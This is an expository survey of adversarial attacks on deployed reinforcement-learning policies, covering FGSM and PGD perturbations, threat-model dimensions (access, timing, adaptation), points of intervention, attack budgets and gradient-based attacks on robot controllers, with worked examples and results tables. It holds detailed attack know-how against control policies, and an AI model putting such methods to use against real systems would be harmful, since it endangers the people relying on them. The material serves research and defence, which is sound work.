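# White-box, causal and online attacks on deployed reinforcement-learning policies

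## Policies, episodes and adversarial examples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the program can observe at that moment. The policy is now usually a neural network. An attack on a deployed policy is a deliberate attempt to interfere with it after training has ended, usually by altering its input so that it acts badly. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for testing policies, gives the example of a spaceship that is landing. A false sensor reading puts the ship higher than it really is, so the policy fires the thrusters late and the ship hits the ground.

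Researchers took the methods for such attacks from image classification, where the attacker has one picture to alter. A policy acts hundreds or thousands of times in a row. Attacks on policies therefore differ in how much the attacker knows about the policy, how much of the run the attacker has seen before acting, and whether the attacker adapts during the run. Researchers often conflate these three differences.

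### Pong as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each transition. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

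Pong, the table-tennis game for the Atari 2600 console, is a good example because researchers have often attacked policies that play it. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation page, the player has the right-hand paddle, the computer has the left-hand one, and there are six actions. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) points out that three of the six are duplicates, since adding the fire button to a move changes nothing. The distinct actions are up, down and stay. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the computer's paddle, −1 when it gets past the policy's own, and 0 otherwise. An episode is one run of the process from start to finish, which in Pong is a game to 21 points. *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (2018) notes that thousands of frames in such a game carry no reward.

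The policy receives an observation rather than the full state. In Pong, the full state is inside the emulator (the program that imitates the console), and the observation is only the picture on the screen. A single picture shows where the ball is but not where it is going. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a network called the deep Q-network (DQN) on raw pixels from seven Atari games. To capture motion, the network takes a frame stack, which consists of the last four pictures, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. The input $x$ is therefore a list of 28,224 numbers.

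The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. Evaluations often drop the discount, and a Pong policy's return is then simply its score minus the computer's, anywhere from −21 to +21. Two functions describe what return to expect from a given point on. The value function $V$ gives the expected return from state $s$ when the policy $\pi$ makes every choice. The action-value function $Q$ gives the expected return when the first action is $a$, whatever $\pi$ would have done, and $\pi$ takes over afterwards:

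$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

Suppose the ball is dropping towards the lower right corner and the paddle is a little too high. *Down* then has a much higher $Q$ than *up*, because *up* loses the point. When the ball is heading to the far side, the two values are nearly equal, because there is time to correct any move. A DQN learns an approximation of $Q$ and always takes the action with the highest value. Other training methods produce a network that directly outputs a probability for each action, often with a second network that estimates $V$. An attacker who obtains these estimates can use them to judge which wrong actions would hurt the agent most.

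Pong is one of the Atari 2600 games in the Arcade Learning Environment, where the policy normally observes screen images and picks from a short list of joystick moves. The other standard test bed is MuJoCo, a physics engine. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven simulated robot tasks for it, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. In these tasks, the policy observes the positions and velocities of body parts instead of pixels.

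### What "deployed" means

A deployed policy has frozen weights, so nothing that happens during an episode changes them. A policy under attack is usually called the victim policy. It goes through each episode once, forwards. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) therefore assumes that the attacker cannot reset the environment or return to an earlier state. Nearly all the experiments take place in simulators, where a restart is one function call, so researchers have to impose this restriction themselves.

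Attacks on training are a different subject. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the usual distinction between poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the data that a model learns from, and adversarial examples, which the attacker feeds to the finished model. Backdoors are harder to classify because the attacker plants a hidden reaction during training that stays dormant until a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the image, appears in use. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) classes them as a training-time threat even though the damage comes later.

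A backdoor trigger and an adversarial perturbation can look the same to someone watching the deployed system, because in both cases a small pattern appears in the observation and the policy errs. The backdoor, however, works only if somebody tampered with the weights beforehand. This tampering can also happen after training. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) lists a method, InfrectroRL, that writes the backdoor directly into a trained network's parameters without needing any data. In the strict sense, an attack on a deployed policy leaves the weights unchanged and exploits weaknesses left by ordinary, untampered training.

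### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

The weaknesses first came to light in image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took up a discovery that Szegedy had made with other colleagues: an attacker could change a correctly classified picture so slightly that people saw no difference, and the network would get it wrong, often with high confidence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem as a maximisation:

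$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that is large when the output is far from $y$. The attacker adds the perturbation $\delta$ to the input. The condition under the "max" means that no single number in the input may change by more than $\epsilon$. Other limits are possible, for instance on the sum of all the changes.

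Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a cheap approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each number in the input, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising that number raises or lowers the loss. FGSM moves every number by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker needs only one backward pass to compute the gradient, but that pass requires the network's weights. FGSM is therefore a white-box attack, meaning one that uses the victim's internals.

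A policy small enough to work through by hand has three input numbers and two actions:

$$Q(x,\text{up}) = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3, \qquad Q(x,\text{down}) = x_1 + x_2 - x_3.$$

At $x=(0.6,\,0.5,\,0.4)$ the values are 1.1 and 0.7, so the policy chooses *up*, which we use as the label. To get a loss with a usable gradient, we convert the two values into probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate each and divide by the sum) and define $L = -\log p(\text{up})$. The gradient of this loss is $-p(\text{down})$ times the *up* weights minus the *down* weights, which is $(1,-2,2)$. Since $p(\text{down})$ is about 0.40, the gradient is roughly $(-0.40,\, 0.80,\, -0.80)$. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and multiplies them by $\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the perturbation is $(-0.1,\, +0.1,\, -0.1)$.

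| | Before | After one FGSM step |
|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) |
| $Q(x,\text{up})$ | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| $Q(x,\text{down})$ | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Chosen action | up | down |

The lead of *up* over *down* fell from 0.4 to −0.1, a drop of $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weight differences, $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. Any $\epsilon$ above 0.08 would therefore have flipped the action. Of the eight ways to move three numbers up or down by 0.1, only this one flips it.

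An example with only three inputs makes the attack look harder than it is. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that an FGSM step shifts a linear output by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with $n$ even though each input still changes by only $\epsilon$. For the 28,224 inputs of a DQN and an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, the shift is about $28m$. Random noise of ±0.001 on the same inputs mostly cancels out. If all the weights have equal size, it typically shifts the output by about $0.17m$, which is smaller by a factor of 168. Gross and colleagues count random sensor noise as a special type of adversarial attack, which may be fair as a classification but obscures how much weaker the noise is.

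FGSM finds the worst possible perturbation for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and at $\epsilon=0.25$ (on pixels that run from 0 to 1) the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on this explanation. It examined how networks behave along the line from an image to its FGSM version, and found significantly more non-linearity in that direction than in a random one. FGSM does fool deep networks, but the reason is disputed.

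If the loss surface bends, one long step in a straight line can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[x-\epsilon,\;x+\epsilon]}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\Big).$$

Each round computes a fresh gradient at the current point, moves by a small $\alpha$, and then clips any number that now differs by more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. Repeating the step would gain nothing in the three-number example, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. On real networks the starting point can matter. To see how much, Mądry and colleagues restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around single images. The searches ended in different places with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their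 evidence comes from two sets of small images, and they noted that it doesn't rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss.

All of this assumes that the input does not change. The result is an offline adversarial example, which is a perturbation computed for one fully known input with no limit on time or retries. A failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, who can restart 100,000 times if necessary.

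### Huang and colleagues carry the method to policies

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied FGSM to game-playing policies. FGSM needs a label to compute its loss, but a frame of Pong, unlike a photograph in a training set, doesn't come with one. They used the action to which the policy gave the most weight, on the assumption that a well-trained policy mostly chooses good actions. The loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's action probabilities and a distribution that puts all its weight on that action, so raising the loss makes the policy less likely to choose it.

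DQN needed one more adjustment because it always takes the highest-valued action. A tiny change in the input almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues computed the perturbation using a softmax over the Q-values, as in the worked example above, but the policy still took the highest-valued action during play.

Huang and colleagues tested policies trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). TRPO and A3C policies, unlike DQN policies, produce action probabilities. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five policies, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the return over ten episodes. In many cases an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were affected most, but some pairings had only one policy good enough to include, so the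 evidence for ranking the algorithms is weak. They also computed perturbations on one policy and used them against another, separately trained policy. The effect was weaker the less the two policies had in common, but it was still considerable for most games.

A change of 0.001 is less than half a grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, where one level is 1/255 of the range, or about 0.004. Saving the image back in 8 bits would therefore round the change away. Huang and colleagues rightly offer this as proof that no human could notice the attack, but it also means that nobody could deliver the attack through an 8-bit screen or camera feed. The attacker has to add the perturbation inside the victim's own software, after the pixel values are converted to decimal numbers.

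A second version of the attack capped the sum of all changes instead of the largest single change, so the attacker could concentrate the changes on a few pixels. At $\epsilon=0.001$, the allowed total is enough to turn about 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white. At equal $\epsilon$, this version did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball and lost the point.

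Huang and colleagues described their study as the first of an attacker who interferes with a reinforcement-learning agent at test time. In their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) credit Behzadan and Munir with showing slightly earlier that DQNs were vulnerable to adversarial examples. The accounts differ because Huang and colleagues had classified Behzadan and Munir's work as interference with training rather than with a deployed agent.

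Using the policy's preferred action as the label rewards the attacker for any change of action, even a harmless one. In Pong, switching from *right* to *right and fire* raises the loss but does not affect the game. The method also treats each frame as a separate image, although the action it causes determines what the next frames show. Attackers trained to exploit this dependence came later.

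## What a threat model for a running policy must specify

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. It can be brief for an image classifier but has to cover more for a running policy, because earlier attacks help determine later observations. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that an episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ ways to choose which steps to attack, not counting the choice of perturbations.

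### Lost reward and wrong actions

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but Lin and colleagues measure an attack on a policy by how much it reduces the reward. Their Pong example shows why the two measures differ. At step 84, the policy needed to move up to meet the ball, and a small perturbation made it move down and miss. At step 25, the ball was far from the paddle, and a perturbation had no effect on the reward.

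The value functions give the exact cost. If the attacker changes one action, from the policy's choice $\pi(s)$ to some other action $a'$, the expected loss is $Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - Q^\pi(s,a')$. Over a whole episode the losses add up:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(V^{\pi}(s_t)-Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],$$

where both expectations run over episodes under attack. To see why, note that $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t+\gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$. Each later $V^\pi$ therefore appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only $V^\pi(s_0)$ and the rewards remain.

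The states $s_t$ on the right-hand side are those the victim reaches under attack. An attacker can therefore do damage by forcing a harmful action now or by steering the victim to states where later errors do more harm. Some terms can be negative, because a trained policy is rarely perfect and the attacker may push it into a better action than the one it would have chosen.

Very few wrong actions can do serious damage. The attack in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) needed only one step in TORCS, a driving simulator, and two in Pong and Breakout. The attacker predicts the next few states for every possible sequence of forced actions, and attacks only if one sequence would do enough harm. In TORCS, harm was the difference between the car's predicted distance from the centre of the road and its expected distance.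 In the paper's example, the attacker waited at step 36 because no sequence would do enough damage, but at step 64 it found one that would put the car in serious danger by step 67.

The attacker cannot reset the episode, which is why Sun and colleagues had to predict and why Tekgul and Marchal rule out iterative attacks that try many altered versions of the current state. An attack also arrives too late if it takes longer to compute than the gap between two observations. In *Online Adversarial Attacks*, Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues (2021) call the resulting situation "transiency", meaning that the attacker cannot return to an input it passed over or attacked without success.

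### Access, timing and adaptation

The perturbation at step $t$ is a function of two things:

$$\delta_t = g_t(K,\, I_t).$$

$K$ is what the attacker knows about the policy, which may be its weights, its answers to queries, or only its past behaviour. $I_t$ is what the attacker knows about the current episode when choosing $\delta_t$.

- **Access** concerns $K$. In a white-box attack it includes the policy's internals. In a black-box attack it contains only inputs, outputs or behaviour.
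- **Timing** concerns how far $I_t$ reaches. In a causal attack, it stops at the current observation $x_t$. In a strictly causal attack, it stops at $x_{t-1}$, so the attacker commits before seeing the present. In a non-causal attack, it includes later observations or the random numbers that will produce them.
- **Adaptation** concerns whether $g_t$ makes any use of events during the episode. If the attacker has settled all the perturbations beforehand, the attack is fixed, however good a view of the episode the attacker has.

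Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, write the strictly causal case as $r_t = g(x_1,\dots,x_{t-d-1})$, where $r_t$ is the perturbation and $d$ is the delay from processing the data and delivering the attack. Even with no delay, the attacker must choose $r_t$ before seeing $x_t$. They describe a trade-off in which waiting lets the attacker see more of the input but leaves less of it to alter.

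A fixed attack can still be non-causal if it relies on knowledge of the future. For example, an attacker who knows the random seed of a game emulator could play through the episode beforehand, prepare a perturbation for each frame, and then apply the perturbations in order without observing the live episode. Usually, though, a fixed attack uses no information from the episode, so it meets even the strictly causal condition.

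Researchers often use "white-box" to cover more than access to the policy. Mladenovic and colleagues note that the usual white-box and black-box threat models implicitly assume a static setting in which the attacker can reach all the data at any time. Schott and colleagues include the policy's training data in white-box knowledge, and possibly a model of the environment. It is clearer to list these separately, as *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) does. Its attacker needs the network's weights, a way to alter the victim's actions, and a copy of the training environment for simulations. An attacker with only the weights could compute how the policy would react to a given observation but could not predict which observation comes next.

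Lee and colleagues' look-ahead attack uses all three. At every step, the attacker simulates the coming steps in the copy, plans a series of perturbations and applies the first one. The copy starts from the same random seed as the real environment, so random events turn out the same way in both. A real attacker would not normally have this advantage. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by contrast, the attacker is another player in a simulated robotics game. It trains against a frozen victim with only black-box access and can change what the victim observes only by moving.

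| Attack | Access | Timing | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One universal perturbation, added to every input (Tekgul and Marchal) | White-box | Uses nothing from the episode | Fixed |
| FGSM on every frame (Huang and colleagues) | White-box | Causal | Adaptive: a new perturbation for each frame |
| Look-ahead attack on actions (Lee and colleagues) | White-box | Non-causal, through the shared seed | Adaptive: a new plan at each step |
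| Hostile opponent (*Adversarial Policies*) | Black-box | Causal | Adaptive: responds to the game |

The three white-box attacks in the table have little in common beyond their access. Some attacks change category partway through an episode. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that averages the gradients over the first $k$ frames of an episode and adds the resulting perturbation to all later frames. The perturbation depends on the particular episode but is fixed after frame $k$. The paper includes both white-box and black-box versions of the attack, which is good evidence that access is separate from category.

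The "temporal dependency" column in Xiao and colleagues' classification shows whether a perturbation draws on other frames, not whether the attack keeps adapting. They label FGSM on every frame "independent" and the averaged perturbation "sequential". These labels can mislead, because the "independent" attack is the more adaptive of the two.

### What information is worth: three stakes

A small example quantifies the effect of timing. An episode has three steps. Each step has a stake, which is the reward the victim collects there unless the attacker destroys it. The stakes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The attacker knows this distribution and can destroy exactly one stake.

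If the attacker picks the step in advance, the expected damage is 0.5, whichever step it is. It is still 0.5 if the attacker can watch the episode but must commit before seeing each stake, because the stakes are independent.

An attacker who sees the current stake before deciding can do better, and the best rule follows from working backwards. At step 3 there is no reason to hold back, so an unused attack is worth 0.5 on average. At step 2, the attacker should strike if the stake exceeds 0.5 and otherwise wait. In general, the expected value of the better of a uniform stake and a sure amount $c$ is

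$$c\cdot c+(1-c)\cdot\frac{1+c}{2}=\frac{1+c^2}{2}.$$

With $c=0.5$ this gives 0.625, the value of waiting at step 1, so the attacker should strike then only if the stake exceeds 0.625. Putting $c=0.625$ into the formula gives an expected damage of about 0.695.

An attacker who sees all three stakes in advance takes the largest, which averages 0.75. Seeing the current stake therefore adds about 0.195 to the blind attacker's average, and seeing future stakes adds only another 0.055. With ten steps instead of three, the averages are 0.5 for the blind attacker, 0.861 for the causal attacker and 0.909 for the attacker with full foresight.

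The causal attacker needs to know the distribution of the stakes to set its thresholds. Mladenovic and colleagues study an attacker without this knowledge who can attack at most $k$ of the $n$ inputs in a stream. They treat this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The attacker watches the first part of the stream without acting, notes the best $k$ values and then attacks inputs whose values match or beat those on this list.

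For $k=1$, the best such method guarantees about 37% of what an attacker with hindsight would get on a very long stream. Mladenovic and colleagues' own algorithm guarantees at least 42.7% for $k=2$ and 47.7% for $k=4$. The causal attacker in the three-stake example gets 93%, but the comparison is loose because the guarantees hold for any set of values and the example uses one convenient distribution. Still, knowing what a normal episode looks like helps the attacker a great deal, and the attacker can learn this by watching earlier episodes, without access to the weights.

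In the example, attacks don't change later stakes, which omits the main feature of an episode. Suppose instead that destroying one stake also destroys half of the next, just as a car that has left its lane enters the next bend in a worse position. An attacker who strikes blindly at step 1 then does $0.5+0.25=0.75$ of damage on average, as much as an attacker with full foresight did in the original version. Knowing how the environment carries damage forward can therefore help an attacker as much as knowing the later stakes in advance.

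The example's assumption of independence is also unrealistic. Successive frames of a game resemble each other, so earlier frames help predict later ones. Gong and colleagues' attacker relies on such regularities to choose perturbations for inputs that have not yet arrived. The example also assumes that every attack works, but a real perturbation may fail to change the action, and the attacker's access to the policy affects whether it succeeds.

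### Where in a time step the attacker can intervene

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four moments, and the attacker can intervene at any of them.

1. **State.** The environment enters state $s_t$. The attacker can replace it with a different state, which then produces the observation and shapes everything after it.
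2. **Observation.** The environment produces $o_t$. The attacker can alter it before it reaches the victim, while the true state stays the same.
3. **Action.** The victim chooses $a_t$. The attacker can substitute another action before the environment carries it out.
4. **Reward.** The environment produces $r_t$. The attacker can change the number that the victim receives.

Xiao and colleagues give examples of how this might happen. Malicious software in the image-processing system could change the pixels of an observation, and an attacker could tamper with a robot's action by exploiting a weakness in its Bluetooth link. They also consider attacks on the dynamics, the rules that lead from one state to the next, such as changing the surface of a road or the way a robot's mass is distributed.

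Schott and colleagues divide interference with the environment more finely. The attacker may change the state after the victim has chosen its action but before the action takes effect, change the transition itself, or change the resulting state. In the first case the victim's action is based on an outdated state, whereas in the last the victim at least sees the changed state before it acts again. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that a state attack could come at more than one moment and place it at the start of the step for simplicity.

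Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation at step $t$ affects the rest of the episode only if it changes a decision. If the policy keeps a frame stack, that decision may come a few steps later. A change to the dynamics directly affects all later steps. A false reward does not affect the behaviour of a frozen policy, which no longer learns from rewards, so Schott and colleagues set reward attacks aside. McMahan and colleagues include them because they calculate the victim's return from the rewards it receives, which the attack falsifies.

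The point of intervention also determines what the attacker can know. An attacker who alters the observation must act before the policy chooses, so if the policy samples its actions, the attacker can only change the probability of each one. An attacker who alters the action already knows which one the policy chose.

McMahan and colleagues compared attacks on the observation, the action and the state in a 10-by-10 grid, where the victim has 20 steps to walk from one corner to the opposite one and avoid lava. It earns 1 for each step at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. The attacker could act only in two areas of the grid, near the other two corners. Without an attack, the victim's return was 3. The best observation attack lowered it to −100, the best action attack to −160, and the best state attack to 0. The state attack did the least damage, even though moving the victim at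 will seems the greatest power of the three. They explain that a victim dropped into lava walks straight out, while false observations and forced actions keep sending it back in. These results come from one small grid, so they don't establish a general ranking.

### Step budgets and episode budgets

Without limits on what they can change, the attacker could replace every observation with a blank screen. McMahan and colleagues express these limits as a set of permitted changes at each moment. The set may depend on everything that has happened so far in the step. Most researchers use simpler limits, such as a step budget, which limits the perturbation at each step, as in $\|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\epsilon$, or an episode budget, which limits the combined perturbations over an episode.

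Some episode budgets limit the number of attacks. Lin and colleagues allow at most $\Gamma$ attacked steps out of $L$, and Sun and colleagues allow at most $N$. The usual reason is stealth. Mladenovic and colleagues argue that some defences store past inputs, so each further attack raises the risk of discovery. They add that attacking every input may also take too much computation. If nobody is monitoring for attacks and computation is plentiful, the case for a strict limit is weak.

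Other episode budgets limit the summed size of the perturbations. Lee and colleagues compare an attacker limited to $b$ on each step with one who has a total of $B$ to distribute freely over several steps. Over four steps with $b=1$ and $B=4$, the first attacker is limited to 1 on each step, while the second can use all 4 on the step where it does the most damage. They found that the second attacker did significantly more damage for the same total. But this attacker also had the look-ahead simulation with the shared seed, so the result does not show how much of the extra damage came from being able to distribute the budget freely.

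Results under different budgets are hard to compare. Lin and colleagues did as much damage in five Atari games as an attack on every step, while attacking a quarter as often. But their optimisation problem, like that of Sun and colleagues, limits the number of attacked steps and leaves the size of each perturbation open. Huang and colleagues limited the size and attacked every step. A claim that two steps suffice therefore means little unless the size limit on each perturbation is also known.

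### The meanings of "online"

The word "online" has at least four meanings in this literature. Mladenovic and colleagues use it to mean that the input arrives as a stream and the attacker cannot undo a choice. Their streams are images for a classifier, so attacking one image does not change the next. Gong and colleagues also study streaming input but use the term "real-time".

Elsewhere, "online" and "real-time" both refer to speed, meaning that the attacker finishes computing before the input is out of date. *ROOM* (2022), which deals with attacks under such time limits, rejects iterative methods as too slow. Tekgul and Marchal call their universal perturbations real-time attacks in the same sense, since they compute the perturbation beforehand and only have to add it to the input during play.

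A third meaning is adaptation within the episode, where the attacker responds to what the victim and the environment have just done. This is the main sense of "online attack" for a running policy, though "adaptive" is clearer. A universal perturbation is fast but not adaptive, and *ROOM* criticises it for not using live observations. McMahan and colleagues use a fourth, broader meaning, in which "online manipulation attacks" include any interference with the live exchange between victim and environment, at any of the four moments in a step.

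"Online" can also refer to training. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018), the victim learns online, updating its weights from a stream of examples, some of which the attacker alters. A policy with frozen weights is not open to this attack.

An attack can be online in one sense but not another. Xiao and colleagues call their averaged perturbation an "online sequential attack" because it uses earlier frames to attack later ones. Tekgul and Marchal object that the attacker has to halt the game while computing the perturbation.

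## White-box and black-box access

An attacker who has the policy's weights can compute a gradient in one backward pass. Other attackers have to get a usable gradient some other way or do without one. Xiao and colleagues classify access by whether the attacker knows the network's architecture, knows its parameters (the weights), and can query it, meaning submit chosen inputs and read the outputs. Their white-box attacker has all three kinds of access, while their black-box attacker lacks the parameters and may also lack the other two.

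### What white-box access can include

These levels of access suit a single network, but a deployed policy has other parts, and an attacker may have only some of them.

Many training methods produce two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates $V$ or $Q$. A deployed robot needs only the actor, so someone who copies its software may not get the critic. A DQN doesn't have a separate actor and critic, because its Q-network is the policy.

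Activations are the intermediate values a network computes. An attacker who has the weights and sees every observation can recompute them, so reading them directly provides no new information. They are more useful to an attacker who can't see what the victim sees, such as an opponent in a game with hidden information.

The operator may also have added a defence, such as a filter or random noise on each observation, and a perturbation computed for the undefended network may then fail. An attacker who knows only the distribution of the noise can average the gradient over many simulated draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Knowing the actual values gives the attacker much more, because the noise can then be treated as a constant. An attack that uses values the defence has not yet drawn is non-causal.

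In some work on poisoning, "white-box" means only that the attacker knows the environment's transition and reward functions. The attacker may know nothing about the victim's network. Two attacks called "white-box" may therefore have no assumptions in common.

### Gradients of Q, of the policy and of V

The FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues pushes a policy away from its preferred action but doesn't control which action replaces it. An attacker who has the Q-values can choose a more harmful action to target. In the 2022 version of their paper, Xiao and colleagues pick the action with the lowest value, $a_{\text{bad}}=\arg\min_a Q(s,a)$, and perturb the observation to push the policy towards it. This does more harm if it succeeds, but a perturbation within $\epsilon$ may not be enough to make the policy choose that action.

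A robot has no short list of actions. Its actor outputs a vector of joint commands $\mu(s)$, and the critic takes both the state and the action as input. The natural attack is to minimise $Q(s,\mu(s+\delta))$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_\delta\, Q\big(s,\mu(s+\delta)\big)=\Big(\frac{\partial \mu(s+\delta)}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\mu(s+\delta)}.$$

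The second factor shows which change of action would reduce performance, and the first shows how to alter the observation to produce that change. The critic's state input has to stay at the true $s$ because the perturbation changes what the robot senses but not where it is.

An attacker without a critic can work on the policy's action probabilities alone and try to change them as much as possible. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, point out that a big change in the probabilities may leave the action as it was. Suppose a policy gives three actions the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and an attack turns them into (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). The first action still wins. A much smaller change, from (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) to (0.37, 0.38, 0.25), puts the second action on top. Qu and colleagues therefore maximise the gap

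$$\tilde D=\max_{j\ne o}\pi_j(s+\delta)-\pi_o(s+\delta),$$

where $o$ is the action the policy would have chosen. If the gap is positive, the action has changed. This is the right target for a policy that always takes its top action. If the policy samples, the first attack is the better one, since it raises the chance of a different action from 10% to 50%, while the second raises it from 60% to 63%.

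Lowering $V$ sounds like the most direct way to do damage, because $V$ is the expected return. But the attacker can lower only the network's estimate of $V$. The true state, and what it is worth, stay the same until the victim does something different. Take a policy with

$$Q(x,\text{up})=2x_1-x_2+x_3,\qquad Q(x,\text{down})=3x_1-2x_2+2x_3-0.7,$$

let $V$ be the larger of the two, and allow each input to change by 0.1.

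| | Input | $Q$(up) | $Q$(down) | $V$ | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | up |
| Attack that lowers $V$ | (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | up |
| Attack that changes the action | (0.7, 0.4, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | down |

The attack on $V$ lowers the estimate exactly as intended but doesn't reduce the victim's expected return. It strengthens the policy's preference for *up*, because the value of *down* falls faster. The opposite perturbation raises the estimate of $V$ but reduces expected return by 0.2. Lowering $V$ changes the action only if the preferred action loses more value than some alternative. In an actor-critic system, even this connection between $V$ and the action is missing, because $V$ comes from a separate network that the actor may never use.

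### State-aware perturbations

All these attacks take one step at a time, and FGSM also changes every number in the observation by the same amount. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) object to both in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their opening experiment, a simulated four-wheeled robot had to reach a goal and avoid hazards. It reached the goal after some small detours when the perturbation was spread evenly over its sensor readings. It ran into hazards and never arrived when the same budget was concentrated on the readings for the area in front.

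Their attack, STAR, takes the direction of the perturbation from the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, and learns its size:

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\big[\beta M(s)+(1-\beta)(1-M(s))\big]\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_s L .$$

STAR uses a mask $M(s)$ of zeros and ones to mark the critical numbers in the observation. It shifts these numbers by $\beta\epsilon$ and the others by $(1-\beta)\epsilon$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A small network produces the mask, and the attacker trains it by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the victim's reward. STAR therefore requires the reward function and a simulator for training, as well as the victim's weights.

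Zhang and colleagues derive STAR's design from two theorems, which give a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack. Both conditions depend on the sum, over all actions, of the attacked policy's probability minus the original policy's. This sum is always zero because each policy's probabilities sum to 1. As printed, the necessary condition therefore always holds, and the sufficient one can hold only if the attack changes nothing, so the case for STAR has to rest on the experiments.

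The victim policies made two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, run forwards. The table gives the victim's average reward per step over 20 episodes. DI²-FGSM is an iterative attack that randomly transforms the input before it computes each gradient.

| Attack | Aliengo ($\epsilon=0.025$) | Drop | ANYmal ($\epsilon=0.1$) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | | 1.141 | |
| Random noise | 0.927 | 1.5% | 1.128 | 1.1% |
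| FGSM | 0.819 | 13.0% | 0.947 | 17.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.701 | 25.5% | 0.804 | 29.5% |
| DI²-FGSM, 20 steps | 0.674 | 28.4% | 0.782 | 31.5% |
| STAR | 0.622 | 33.9% | 0.714 | 37.4% |

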